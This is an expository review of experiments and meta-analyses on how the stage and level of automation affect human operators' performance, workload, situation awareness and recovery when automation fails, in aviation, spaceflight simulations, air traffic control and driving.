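Larger samples would narrow these ranges, but only for the conditions the testers chose. Hansman's slides distinguish internal threats, such as low oil pressure or an engine fire, from external ones, such as traffic, terrain and weather. Engineers can usually define an engine well enough to calculate how an alarm on it will perform. The outside world may not be well defined, and the performance of an alarm for external threats also depends on how the aircraft moves and how the pilot responds. The sepsis program's *q* depends on external conditions too, such as a new strain of infection or a laboratory that changes its units.

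The failure rate may also change without anyone noticing. Tan et al. describe automation whose reliability falls with no indication on the display, so operators have to infer the drop from a few scattered errors while they work. A level of automation calculated for the old failure rate would then be wrong, and the staff would have grown used to trusting the automation.

Researchers can measure *r* for an unexpected failure only once per person. After the first failure, people expect another and watch more closely, so later trials give values of *r* that are too favourable. In the S-PRINT experiment, the aid disappeared unexpectedly only once, at the end.

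## Laboratory experiments that compare stages

To measure how the type or level of automation affects people's recovery from failures, researchers give several groups the same task, each with different automation, and then make the automation fail. If they assign people to the groups at random, the groups should differ only by chance at the start, so a clear difference in recovery is probably due to the automation. Researchers can rarely draw that conclusion from accident records, because highly automated ships and aircraft also tend to be newer, with different crews and routes.

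The researchers also have to record how people respond to the failure. In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance*, the computer chose the wrong weapon for the last target in each automated trial, but only to keep the pilots watching. Under full automation, the only targeting data came from asking the pilots how many targets the system had correctly destroyed. The experiment shows how automating one task affects the others, but provides little evidence of how pilots cope with automation errors.

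Automation can give a wrong answer, stop working, or miss something without giving any sign of it. The effects of stage and level seem to differ across these failures, which helps explain why similar experiments have produced different results.

### Wrong information and wrong recommendations

*Status or Recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990) was the only direct comparison of information and decision aids that Parasuraman and colleagues could cite in 2000. In a simulated air defence task, participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An imperfect aid showed some participants its identification of the aircraft and others a recommended response. Wrong recommendations harmed performance more than wrong identifications did.

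This result is not obvious, because someone who believes a false report that an aircraft is hostile will attack it, just like someone who obeys a false instruction to attack. The aids can have different effects only if people treat them differently. A person told what the aircraft probably is must still decide what to do, and may notice while deciding that its speed or course does not fit. A person given a recommendation can skip that step. Parasuraman and colleagues gave much the same reason for expecting decision automation to harm situation awareness. However, one experiment on one task was weak support for advice about all kinds of systems.

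Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared four aids in *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*. Eighteen people picked out the most dangerous enemy unit and chose a friendly unit to attack it. One aid only supplied information for this choice. The other three automated the decision to different extents, showing all the options, a short list, or a single best option. These correspond roughly to levels 2, 3 and 4 of the ten-level scale. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time.

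People made decisions faster with reliable automation than by hand. When aids that were 80% reliable gave wrong information or advice, people decided less accurately with any of the three decision aids than with the information aid, and least accurately with the one that gave a single recommendation. When the aids were 60% reliable, the stage of automation made no difference.

The likely reason is that people hardly rely on an aid that is wrong two times in five, whatever its stage, but trust one that is right four times in five enough to be misled by it. If so, the choice of stage matters more as automation improves. However, few designers would install a decision aid that fails even one time in five, and the experiment cannot show whether the gap between the stages would grow, level off or shrink at 99% reliability. It does count against treating level 4 as a boundary below which decision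 aids are harmless. All three decision aids were at or below that level, the highest that Parasuraman and colleagues normally allowed for risky decisions, and all three did more damage than the information aid when they were wrong.

A recommendation can also have more influence than its level suggests. In *Automated decision aids*, Loft and co-workers (2023) had people judge whether aircraft would come into conflict, with aids of varying reliability. People with an aid were more accurate than people working by hand when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong. The researchers used a computational model to estimate how much people weighed the aid's advice against what they saw themselves, and how much the aid triggered their response more directly. The study did not vary the stage, but if a level 4 suggestion triggers the response, the person is hardly making the decision,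 although the scale assumes that they are.

### One wrong diagnosis at three stages

In a more elaborate experiment by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, the effect of wrong advice did not depend on the stage. The participants, 56 engineering students, supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. The system automatically kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within limits until a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve. An alarm then came on, and the student had to find the cause, order the right repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand during the 60-second repair. Students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever one appeared.

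The researchers assigned the students at random to four groups of 14. Each aid did everything that the previous one did and added another stage:

| Group | What the aid did after an alarm | What was left to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing | Diagnosis, planning and control |
| Analysis | Named the cause | Checking the diagnosis, planning and control |
| Decision | Also listed the necessary actions | Checking the diagnosis and carrying out the actions |
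| Action | Also carried out the actions, if the student confirmed them | Checking and confirming |

The action aid was therefore at level 5 of the ten-level scale, and the decision aid was close to level 4. The experiment had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the three aided groups used their aids in the blocks between. All the aids gave the same diagnoses, which were correct for 18 faults in a row and then wrong for one more. The students knew that their aid was reliable but not perfect, and the researchers had warned them to check it.

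In ordinary use, all the aids raised the share of correct diagnoses to about 100%, compared with 91% for the manual group in the same blocks. The action aid brought additional benefits:

| Measure | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify a fault | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Time that oxygen was outside its limits | 142.5 s | 137.6 s | 103.1 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

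Naturally, oxygen stayed within its limits longer when the machine also handled control. The faster diagnosis is more surprising, because all three aids displayed the same message. Students with the action aid evidently accepted it sooner. For the most complex faults, they also skipped more of the necessary checks, mainly the tests that would have distinguished between two possible causes.

Yet they were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis. Only one student in the manual group got the same fault wrong, so the aids caused errors, but errors were not more common at later stages. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. If 5 of 14 students in one group made the error, about 11 or 12 of 14 in another would have had to make it for a statistically significant difference.

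The task may also explain why the stage mattered for Rovira and colleagues but not in this experiment. In the capsule, the diagnosis practically determined the repair, so a student who believed a valve was leaking had little left to decide. An analysis aid that names one cause works much like a recommendation, whereas one that showed the probability of each cause would leave more of the choice to the person. Experiments on "analysis" aids can therefore produce different results because the aids leave people different amounts to decide.

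Manzey and colleagues' results only partly support their recommendation of medium levels of automation, such as their decision aid, as a compromise between benefits and drawbacks. The decision aid avoided the problems that the action aid caused when students returned to manual control. But students' routine performance with it was almost the same as with the analysis aid, and it caused just as many wrong repairs, so this experiment gives a designer little reason to add recommendations to a good diagnosis.

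The results also allow a rough comparison between an aid and no aid. Let *q* be the share of diagnoses that are wrong. Aided students made almost no errors when the diagnosis was right, and 18 of 42 (43%) followed it when it was wrong, so their error rate would be about 0.43 × *q*. The manual group's error rate was about 9%, so the aid reduces wrong repairs as long as *q* is below about 21%. In the experiment *q* was 1 in 19, or about 5%, which gives an error rate of 2.3%. Working by hand would have been better only if errors caused by the aid were at least four times as harmful as unaided errors. This estimate assumes that people would follow a wrong diagnosis equally often at any *q*, but people who see more wrong diagnoses probably check more carefully.

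Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. These 11 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. The researchers suspected that the 11 had looked at the readings without taking them in.

They tested this in a second experiment with 88 students, all using the action aid. As soon as a student accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about the readings. Eleven students followed the diagnosis. Six of them had not checked everything. The other five had, but four could not correctly report what they had just looked at. Parasuraman and colleagues required access to raw data when information automation is unreliable, but this access is not enough by itself, because people can look at the data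 and still miss that they contradict the diagnosis.

Experience of failure helped much more. Of the 44 students who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, 2 followed the one at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had seen only correct diagnoses. Whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times in between made no significant difference. A designer could therefore reduce such errors at any level by letting operators experience a failure in training. The share of students who follow a first wrong diagnosis also varies widely between similar experiments. It was 21% in one earlier experiment by the same research group and 75% in another, a wider range than the one between the three stages.

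### When the automation stops

The level of automation has clearer effects when the automation breaks down and the person has to go back to doing the whole task than when it keeps running but gives a wrong answer that the person has to reject.

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, varied how much control people kept, and then made the system fail. People took longer to make decisions after the failure, and slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness. How much awareness people lost depended on their level of control. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause of this loss was a shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

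Manzey and colleagues reported the greatest loss in the group whose system acted with the person's consent, which is level 5 on the ten-level scale. If that is right, a person can consent without still being in the loop. Olson and Sarter similarly found that pilots often approved actions without noticing a conflict in them.

Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, divided a task more finely, into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They designed levels of automation that assigned each function to the person, the computer or both. Thirty people performed a simulated task at various levels of automation. The task required both thought and manual control, and the automation failed several times.

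Automating implementation improved performance most while the system worked, and it also impaired recovery most after a failure. Automating option selection improved performance only slightly, but it reduced workload and increased situation awareness. When the person and the computer generated options together, they did worse than either alone.

Two of these results fit the 2000 model poorly. Parasuraman and colleagues expected automated decisions to reduce situation awareness, but here it rose. People may have had more capacity to watch the display because they no longer had to make the choices. The result for shared option generation suggests that performance at a middle level of automation does not always fall between performance at the levels on either side of it. Two people can lose time comparing lists that either could have written alone, and the same probably happens when a person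 works with a computer.

The harm from automating implementation seems to depend on whether carrying out the action takes skill. An air traffic controller who transfers an aircraft with one key press loses no important ability, because doing it manually takes only a few more key presses or a short conversation. But a person who steadies a changing process by hand has to learn how it responds.

The last block of the life-support experiment supports this explanation. Without the aids, students in all three groups diagnosed faults at least as well as in the first block, and faster. The analysis and decision groups had also become much better at keeping the oxygen within its limits, but the action group had become slightly worse. The effect was weak, and Manzey and colleagues combined the analysis and decision groups to test it. It is still plausible, because only the action group had spent two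 hours without controlling the system by hand. Students who had accepted the aid's diagnoses may have kept their own diagnostic skills because they went on checking the readings.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch described this as a sign of skill loss. "Missed learning" may be a better term, because the students had first encountered the system only the day before. The result is more relevant to trainees who learn a job with the automation already in place than to experts who have done it by hand for many years.

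An earlier study with a similar life-support simulation had the opposite result. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002), in *Automated Fault-Management in a Simulated Spaceflight Micro-World*, compared an aid that recommended actions with a level 6 aid, which carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. After the aid broke down completely, people who had used the level 6 version did better by hand. They had spent more time checking its diagnoses.

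The fixed veto period may explain this. At level 6, the person had a set time in which to object, and agreeing quickly did not make the repair start sooner. With the action aid in the later experiment, a student who confirmed at once saved time. The fixed period therefore removed a reason to hurry, but it also means that the two aids differed in time pressure as well as in level. Strong practice effects make the result harder to interpret. Even so, it suggests that designers can influence how carefully people check by changing what they gain from checking quickly, without changing the stage.

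### Failures without a warning

When automation that works almost all the time misses something, the person has to discover the failure and deal with it, whereas a breakdown is obvious.

Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014) compared stages of automation using a simulated robotic arm similar to the one in the MIDAS-FAST model. Thirty-six people acted as astronauts moving the arm to a target. One kind of automation recommended camera views and another helped control the arm's path. Each had versions at earlier and later stages. In some scenarios, either the path automation or a separate hazard-avoidance system failed.

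Each later stage improved performance and reduced workload while the automation was reliable, but had severe consequences when it failed. Li and colleagues attributed the risk of catastrophe to failures that go unnoticed or are difficult to recover from, and preferred a medium stage. As in the hospital calculation, whether a medium stage is best in practice depends on how often the real arm's automation fails and how much harm a collision would do. An experiment with failures frequent enough to study will make the later stages look worse than they would be in years of mostly uneventful use.

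*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which is also one of the most recent. In simulated air traffic control, 204 students, 102 in each of two groups, accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off at the other side, and prevented conflicts, defined as aircraft coming within 5 nautical miles of each other at the same height. They first spent an hour judging pairs of aircraft without help and half an hour practicing by hand, then completed three half-hour scenarios with automation.

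For one group, the computer highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same height on converging paths. Some of these would pass safely, so the student had to judge which pairs were in conflict and then intervene. For the other group, the computer resolved conflicts by sending one aircraft 1,000 feet higher and recorded this in a log, which is roughly level 7 on the ten-level scale. Both kinds of automation were 80% reliable, working for 24 of the 30 conflicts and failing on the same six.

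The table gives the size of each difference as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The values marked "about" are calculated from the published test statistics.

| Measure | Result | *d* | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to resolve a conflict that the automation missed | 12.1 s longer with automatic resolution | 0.46 | < .01 |
| Share of those conflicts resolved | No significant difference | about 0.2 | .14 |
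| False alarms | More with highlighting | 0.63 | < .001 |
| Workload | Trend towards higher with highlighting | about 0.25 | .08 |
| Trust in the automation | Higher with automatic resolution | 0.95 | < .001 |

A *d* of 0.46 is moderate. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had used highlighting would be faster about 63% of the time. The delay could still matter in the air, because an aircraft flying at 510 knots, a typical speed in the simulation, covers 1.7 nautical miles in 12.1 seconds, which is a third of the required separation. The times cover only the conflicts that students eventually resolved.

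The groups did not differ significantly in missed conflicts, but this does not show that they were equally good at catching them, because an experiment with 102 people in each group would detect a true *d* of 0.2 only about three times in ten. Other experiments still show a similar pattern. Endsley and Kiris found slower decisions after a failure, and the students in the life-support experiment stayed accurate at diagnosis but controlled the oxygen less well. In these experiments, people who had relied on a high level of automation could usually still do the task, but needed more time or did it less smoothly. How much this matters depends on how much time the situation allows, which varies between jobs much more than the delay does.

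The benefits of automatic resolution were less certain. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure how well each group handled ordinary conflicts, and the difference in workload could easily be due to chance. Their results therefore partly confirm the lumberjack effect, which Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, found on average across earlier studies.

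The false alarms probably had more to do with this particular aid than with information automation in general. The scenarios contained 18 near misses, pairs that came close but stayed far enough apart, and the computer highlighted these as well as the 24 conflicts it caught. At most 24 of every 42 highlighted pairs were therefore real conflicts. A more selective aid of the same type might have caused fewer false alarms, though at the risk of not highlighting some real conflicts.

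The two groups also differed by more than one stage. Highlighting is information automation, while automatic resolution covers analysis, decision and action. The experiment gives good evidence that automating these three stages together slows recovery, but it cannot show whether the delay came from the automated decision or the automated action. In the life-support experiment, where each aid added only one stage, the loss of manual control appeared when action was automated.

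Griffiths and colleagues also asked students every three minutes how they felt. When a student's workload rose by one point on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving the next conflict that the automation missed fell by a factor of 1.75. A student who would normally resolve 80% of such conflicts would then resolve about 70%. Greater fatigue also reduced the odds, and greater trust improved them. The researchers found no evidence that these effects depended on the type of automation.

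The effect of workload complicates the usual argument for keeping operators busy so that they stay in the loop. Less automation may keep them better informed while also overloading them, so that they miss failures. But the link between an operator's state and recovery is not yet consistent enough to guide adaptive automation. An earlier study by the same group, also with 102 students and the same automatic resolution, found that rising trust slowed recovery and that workload had no effect, but the 2025 experiment confirmed neither result.

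### Practice, expertise and rare failures

All of these experiments were short. Students used their aids for two hours in the life-support experiment and for an hour and a half in the air traffic control experiment. Manzey and colleagues pointed out that complacency and problems with returning to manual control normally develop over months or years, so the weak effects they measured might be stronger in real work. That is right for skill loss but less clear for complacency. Years of work can make operators careless, but they also give them time to learn which of the automation's outputs need checking.

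Most of the participants were also students with a few hours' training. An experienced controller may recognise at a glance a conflict that a student has to work out, and so lose less by being out of the loop, but the controller also has more skill to lose. The conclusion that the automation caused the differences between the groups still holds, but those differences could be larger or smaller in a control room.

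The failure rate is the most artificial part of the design. The automation missed one conflict in five, far more than any working system could be allowed to miss. If it had missed 1 in 10,000, a student facing the simulation's 20 conflicts an hour would have had to work for 500 hours, on average, to see one failure. The 102 students in one group faced 3,060 conflicts in total, so they would probably have seen none.

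Frequent failures also make people more careful, as the second life-support experiment showed, so an average over six failures may hide a much larger effect on the first failure. It may also hide differences between stages if people check every kind of automation equally carefully once a failure has surprised them.

Researchers can account for expertise by testing professionals, as Sarter and Schroeder did with pilots and Metzger and Parasuraman did with air traffic controllers. The rarity of automation failures is harder to reproduce, because even professionals spend only hours in a simulator and generally know that researchers have planned something for them to notice.

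## Pooled results across experiments

Most experiments that compare stages of automation are small, and their results conflict. Pooling them in a meta-analysis can reveal recurring effects too weak for one experiment to detect, and it reduces the influence of any one task's peculiarities. Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey pooled 18 experiments to test the lumberjack effect, which they named after a saying about trees, "the higher they are, the farther they fall". Their meta-analysis appeared online in 2013 and in print in 2014.

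The lumberjack effect is a set of four predictions. As automation increases, routine performance should improve and workload should fall, but situation awareness should decline and people should cope worse when the automation fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, give the example of a system that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. The more it does, the faster and more accurate the surgeons should be while it works correctly, and the more their performance should suffer when it makes an error.

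The four predictions are linked. If a machine does more of a task, the person has attention to spare and may spend it on other work. The person then pays less attention to the automated task, knows less about its state and is less ready to take it over. These effects may not follow if the automation is too clumsy to free attention, or if people use their spare attention to watch the automated task more closely.

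### Degree of automation

To test these predictions, the researchers had to decide which of two systems was more automated. The four-stage model gives each system four levels and no total, so they introduced a single ordering, the **degree of automation**. It rests on three postulates, each of which assumes that everything else is equal:

- a higher level within a stage is more automation;
- a later stage is more automation;
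- a combination of higher levels and more automated stages is therefore more automation.

Onnasch and colleagues distinguished four ways in which two systems can differ. The hospital examples in the table are invented.

| Difference between the systems | System A | System B | More automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level only | Offers a short list of drugs | Recommends one drug | B |
| Stage only | Names the most likely diagnosis | Names the best treatment | B |
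| B has a later stage and a higher level | Sorts the readings by urgency | Chooses a treatment and orders it | B |
| A has a higher level, B has a later stage | Makes a complete diagnosis | Lists every possible treatment | Cannot be ranked |

The postulates conflict when one system has a higher level of automation but the other automates a later stage. Comparing the two would require knowing how many steps up in level equal one step along the stages, and Onnasch and colleagues doubted that anyone could measure this. They reported that none of the 18 experiments made such a comparison. Designers still face this trade-off when they follow the 2000 advice to prefer high analysis automation and low decision automation, but the degree of automation cannot express it.

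The "stage only" case has a milder form of the same problem. It assumes that a level of analysis can equal a level of decision, but the 2000 paper gave a numbered scale only for decisions. The problem is small when the more automated system does everything the other one does and more, as with the aids in the life-support experiment. Onnasch and colleagues noted that automation of a later stage usually comes with automation of the earlier ones.

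### From experiments to ranks

Onnasch and colleagues searched databases, journals and conference proceedings from 1990 onwards, and asked colleagues for unpublished reports. They included studies that compared at least two degrees of automation on at least one relevant measure. Because the studies measured different things, they sorted the measures into six groups, including routine performance, manual performance after the automation failed completely, workload and situation awareness.

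A standard meta-analysis averages effect sizes across studies. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues used ranks instead. Within each study, they ranked the conditions separately by degree of automation and by performance. Two conditions tied on performance unless the difference between them was statistically significant.

They then calculated Kendall's tau (τ), which measures how well two rankings agree. It compares the conditions in pairs. If *P* is the number of pairs, *C* the number in which the more automated condition did better, *D* the number in which it did worse, and *T* the number tied on performance, then, with no ties in degree,

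τ = (*C* − *D*) / √(*P* × (*P* − *T*))

Suppose a study compares three aids, and people do significantly better with the most automated one than with the other two, which do not differ. Of the three pairs, two favour more automation and one is a tie, so τ is 2 / √(3 × 2), or 0.82. If all three aids differ in the expected order, τ is 1. With only two conditions, τ can only be 1, 0 or −1.

Finally, Onnasch and colleagues averaged τ across the studies and tested whether the average differed from zero in the predicted direction. Each study counted equally, whatever its size.

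The ranking made it possible to combine results from a decision task with results from a robotic arm, but it discarded the size of each effect. A significant delay of one second gets the same score as a significant delay of one minute. A small study that misses significance scores zero, as if it had shown that automation made no difference. The later experiment by Griffiths and colleagues would probably score −1 for return-to-manual performance, because the group with more automation was slower to resolve missed conflicts, although it did not resolve significantly fewer of them.

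Designers cannot use the pooled figures to calculate the expected harm of two levels, because τ gives only the direction in which recovery tends to change, not the probability of recovery.

### What the 18 experiments found

| Measure | Studies | Average τ | Results of individual studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 12 positive, 3 zero, 1 negative |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 5 negative, 3 zero or almost zero, 1 positive |
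| Secondary task, routine | 8 | +0.29 | 3 positive, 5 zero |
| Secondary task, after a breakdown | 3 | 0 | 3 zero |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 6 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 5 negative, 4 zero, 2 positive |

A secondary task is one that people do alongside the main task, and better performance on it suggests that the main task leaves them more capacity. All the averages have the predicted sign except one, which is zero. In seven of the eight studies with figures for both routine and return-to-manual performance, more automation was more favourable to routine performance than to return-to-manual performance. The exception was Metzger and Parasuraman's study of air traffic controllers, which had a score of zero on every measure.

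The gain in routine performance is the best-supported result (*p* < .001). The declines in return-to-manual performance (*p* = .03) and situation awareness (*p* ≈ .05) rest on fewer studies and are less certain. Both of these *p*-values come from one-tailed tests, which test for an effect only in the predicted direction. One-tailed tests are defensible here because the researchers stated their prediction beforehand, but two-tailed tests would double the *p*-values, and neither decline would be significant at the usual 5% level.

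The pooled experiments offer little support for the common assumption that a higher degree of automation reliably makes work feel easier. Onnasch and colleagues reported a *p*-value of .056 for workload, but their test statistic, −1.284 for 12 studies, corresponds to about .11. Two of the studies found strong effects in the opposite direction, with people rating their workload higher when there was more automation.

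The result for situation awareness is also hard to interpret because Onnasch and colleagues counted errors that might come from poor awareness, as well as direct tests such as SAGAT. These errors included following wrong advice and missing a problem that the automation had failed to announce, which are themselves failures to cope with faulty automation. A study that recorded many of them would therefore appear to show that automation reduces awareness, when it had measured only the poor performance that reduced awareness is supposed to explain.

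Averages can also hide a pattern within a study. If people recover best with the least automated of three systems, worst with the middle one and moderately well with the most automated one, τ is −0.33, which looks like a mild lumberjack effect. One of the nine return-to-manual scores has this value. It comes from the spaceflight experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, in which people recovered better with an aid that acted unless vetoed than with one that only recommended actions.

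### The boundary between analysis and decision

Onnasch and colleagues found that practice time, professional experience, the number of simultaneous tasks and display design made no visible difference to the strength of the trade-off, although they acknowledged that 18 studies gave them little statistical power to detect one.

Whether automation helped people choose an action did seem to matter. Six studies compared automation that did this with automation that only supported the assessment of a situation. In these six, the average τ was +0.68 instead of +0.51 for routine performance, and −0.90 instead of −0.34 for return-to-manual performance. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that people become much more vulnerable to failures once automation crosses a critical boundary between information analysis and action selection. They attributed this to the generation effect, which would leave people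 who choose actions themselves better prepared to take over.

If this is right, it is the strongest evidence for the advice of 2000, which set its limit at the same place. Besides the experiments by Crocoll and Coury, Rovira and colleagues, and Manzey and colleagues, the six include Sarter and Schroeder's study of pilots. Cummings and Mitchell (2007) studied people supervising several unmanned aircraft, and Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011) studied decision aids used by people who had lost sleep. The individual scores of all six are as follows:

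| Study | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance |
|---|---|---|
| Crocoll and Coury | +0.71 | Not measured |
| Cummings and Mitchell | 0 | Not measured |
| Manzey and colleagues | +0.91 | −0.82 |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rovira and colleagues | +0.84 | Not measured |
| Sarter and Schroeder | +1.00 | Not measured |

Only two of the six studies have return-to-manual scores. Their average is −0.91, which is the reported −0.90 apart from rounding. The claim that failures are much worse beyond the boundary therefore rests on two experiments, both from the same Berlin research group, and two members of that group also wrote the meta-analysis. (The routine scores average +0.74, a little above the reported +0.68, but that does not affect the argument.)

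Even these two do not clearly place the boundary between analysis and decision. In the life-support experiment, manual control got worse only in the group whose aid also carried out the actions. The formula gives a τ of −0.82 for three aids when people do worse with the most automated one and equally well with the other two. The drop in that study therefore came between decision and action, one stage later than the claimed boundary.

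The two Berlin studies also contribute much of the overall return-to-manual result. Without them, the average τ weakens from −0.34 to −0.17 across the remaining seven studies, and the same one-tailed test gives a *p*-value of about .14. The Berlin experiments were well run and should not be discarded, but a conclusion that depends so heavily on one laboratory and one kind of task needs replication elsewhere.

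The pooled results for failures leave out some of the most relevant evidence. Crocoll and Coury, and later Rovira and colleagues, compared wrong recommendations directly with wrong information and found that the recommendations did more harm, which favours the boundary. The meta-analysis defined return-to-manual performance as performance after a complete breakdown, and neither study has a score for that or for situation awareness. The pooled figure that seems to establish the boundary therefore comes from a different kind of failure.

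Griffiths and colleagues designed their air traffic control experiment to cross the same boundary, and noted that other researchers had criticised the claim. With 204 students, it is a much better test than most of the original 18, and its result is in the predicted direction. But it automated decision and action together, so it cannot show exactly where the boundary lies. The boundary is a reasonable working hypothesis, supported by experiments on wrong advice and by a plausible mechanism, but the −0.90 adds little support.

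### Whether a middle level is best

Onnasch and colleagues concluded that every increase in the degree of automation seems to add some risk when people have to return to manual control, so no intermediate level avoids that risk entirely. A designer can favour routine performance and workload, or awareness and manual skill, but not both. Endsley and Kiris had suggested that an intermediate level might offer most of the benefits while keeping people in the loop. Onnasch and colleagues had also considered whether the harm from automation failure might stay flat as automation increased and then rise steeply. In that case, the best design would lie just before the rise, with nearly all the benefits and hardly any of the harm.

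They therefore advised that people keep at least some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a return to manual control is a serious concern. Parasuraman and colleagues gave similar advice on risky decisions.

The data cannot fully support the claim about every step, because Kendall's tau measures whether performance tends to fall as automation rises and cannot show whether it falls gradually or all at once. The claimed boundary is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion. If most of the performance loss appears when automation starts choosing actions, a system that stops just short of that point comes close to the good compromise that Onnasch and colleagues rejected. Their position is consistent if the loss before the boundary is small but not zero, but the experiments are too few and too coarse to distinguish a small loss from none.

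Onnasch and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits. They noted that they had few studies, could not put degrees of automation on a scale with equal steps, and lost detail by coding effects only as significant or not, which they thought might have made them underestimate the trends. They also urged caution about the link between reduced awareness and poor recovery because they had too little data.

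Another limit is that 14 of the 18 studies used students. Jamieson and Skraaning examined the other four and argued that those studies could not justify applying the results to complex work. One used military personnel for a task outside their expertise, and another used military personnel whose experience only partly overlapped with an imagined future job. Only Metzger and Parasuraman's air traffic controllers and Sarter and Schroeder's airline pilots were doing something like their own work. The controllers' scores were all zero and the pilots had a score only for routine performance, so neither study provided evidence that more automation worsens performance after a failure.

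Wickens and colleagues later called the lack of real operators in complex settings an obvious drawback, and explained that few data from such operators existed in 2013. They were defending the lumberjack effect against a challenge involving nuclear control rooms, and said that whether the effect applies to real work remained an open question.

They also described the inclusion rule more strictly than the original paper had, saying that each study had to measure either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure. But five of the 18 studies have a score for neither. The estimate of automation's costs therefore uses at most 13 studies, while the estimate of its benefits uses 16.

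### Pooled studies of driving

Studies of automated driving provide a check on some of these results because they have tested many drivers, more recently on real roads. The car controls its speed, steering or both, so the action stage is highly automated, along with the sensing and choices needed for it. These studies usually compare automated with manual driving, or automating speed or steering alone with automating both, and seldom compare stages.

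De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, pooled 37 studies with 1,049 participants. Adaptive cruise control keeps a set distance from the car ahead while the driver steers, and the reviewers counted any system that controlled both speed and steering as highly automated driving. Many studies omitted the standard deviations needed to calculate effect sizes, so the reviewers averaged the raw scores, which also shows how large the differences are.

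| Measure | Studies | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported workload, 0 to 100% | 32 | 43.5% | 38.6% | 22.7% |
| Tasks completed on a display in the car, relative to manual driving | 12 | 100% | 112% | 261% |

Automating speed alone lowered reported workload by about 5 points, and automating both speed and steering lowered it by about 21. De Winter and colleagues explained the difference by how often drivers have to look at the road. People who steer need to check the road at least every three seconds, so cruise control leaves them little time for anything else. When the car also steers, they can look away for much longer, which is why they completed over two and a half times as many tasks on the display.

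Nearly all the studies in this review took place in simulators, and the average session lasted an hour, including training, which limits the review's support for the idea that more automation means less workload. In *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, Vasta and Biondi (2025) pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants and reached a different result. They examined partial automation, in which the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must supervise it at all times. Nineteen of the studies used cars on real roads. They expressed each difference in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

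| Measure | Difference from manual driving | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.039 | No significant difference |
| Looking away from the road and other driving-related areas | 0.513 | More with automation |
| Doing other tasks, all studies | 0.281 | More with automation |
| Doing other tasks, simulators | 0.756 | More with automation |
| Doing other tasks, real roads | 0.109 | No significant difference |

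The 95% confidence interval for workload runs from −0.08 to 0.15, so a medium or large average reduction is very unlikely. Differences in method help reconcile the two reviews. De Winter and colleagues used questionnaires for their main result, and their category included cars that drivers did not have to supervise. Vasta and Biondi also included bodily signals and reaction times. On questionnaires alone, they too found lower workload with automation, by 0.226, though not significantly. The difference was clearer, at 0.578, when drivers had another task to do both with and without automation, and nearly vanished when they had no other task.

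By contrast, drivers responded slightly more slowly to test signals during automated driving. Researchers normally interpret slow responses as a sign of high workload, but drivers can also respond slowly because they have too little to do. As in the older laboratory studies, the apparent effect of automation on workload depends partly on the measure researchers choose.

Vasta and Biondi's result matters for the four-stage model because reducing workload is one of the main reasons to automate. A driver who has to supervise a car may work about as hard as one who drives it. The much larger benefit that De Winter and colleagues found probably requires drivers to be free to stop watching, which is only safe if the car can manage without them or give them enough warning.

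Data on where drivers looked give better support for the lumberjack effect. Drivers looked away from the road more during automated driving, and this increase did not differ significantly between simulators and real roads. Vasta and Biondi found no sign in these studies of publication bias, the tendency to publish only striking results. They found signs of it for workload and for other tasks, so those two averages may be too large. They suggested that drivers look for something to do because supervising is boring, which would explain how attention can leave the road while workload stays the same.

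Drivers may withdraw more attention from automation as they gain experience with it. Two of the studies compared drivers used to partial automation with drivers who were not, and only the experienced drivers engaged more in other tasks when the car was driving. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that short experiments with novices could understate how much attention people withdraw from automation they have come to trust.

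Looking away does not always lower situation awareness. De Winter and colleagues cite a study of an automated military convoy in which drivers told to look for objects beside the road spotted 47% of them, compared with 39% when they drove themselves. In a simulator study where drivers had other visual tasks, those in the automated car noticed 63% of sudden roadside objects, compared with 77% in manual driving. The effect of automation on awareness depends on what drivers do with the attention it frees, which may be one reason the 18 laboratory studies disagreed so much about situation awareness.

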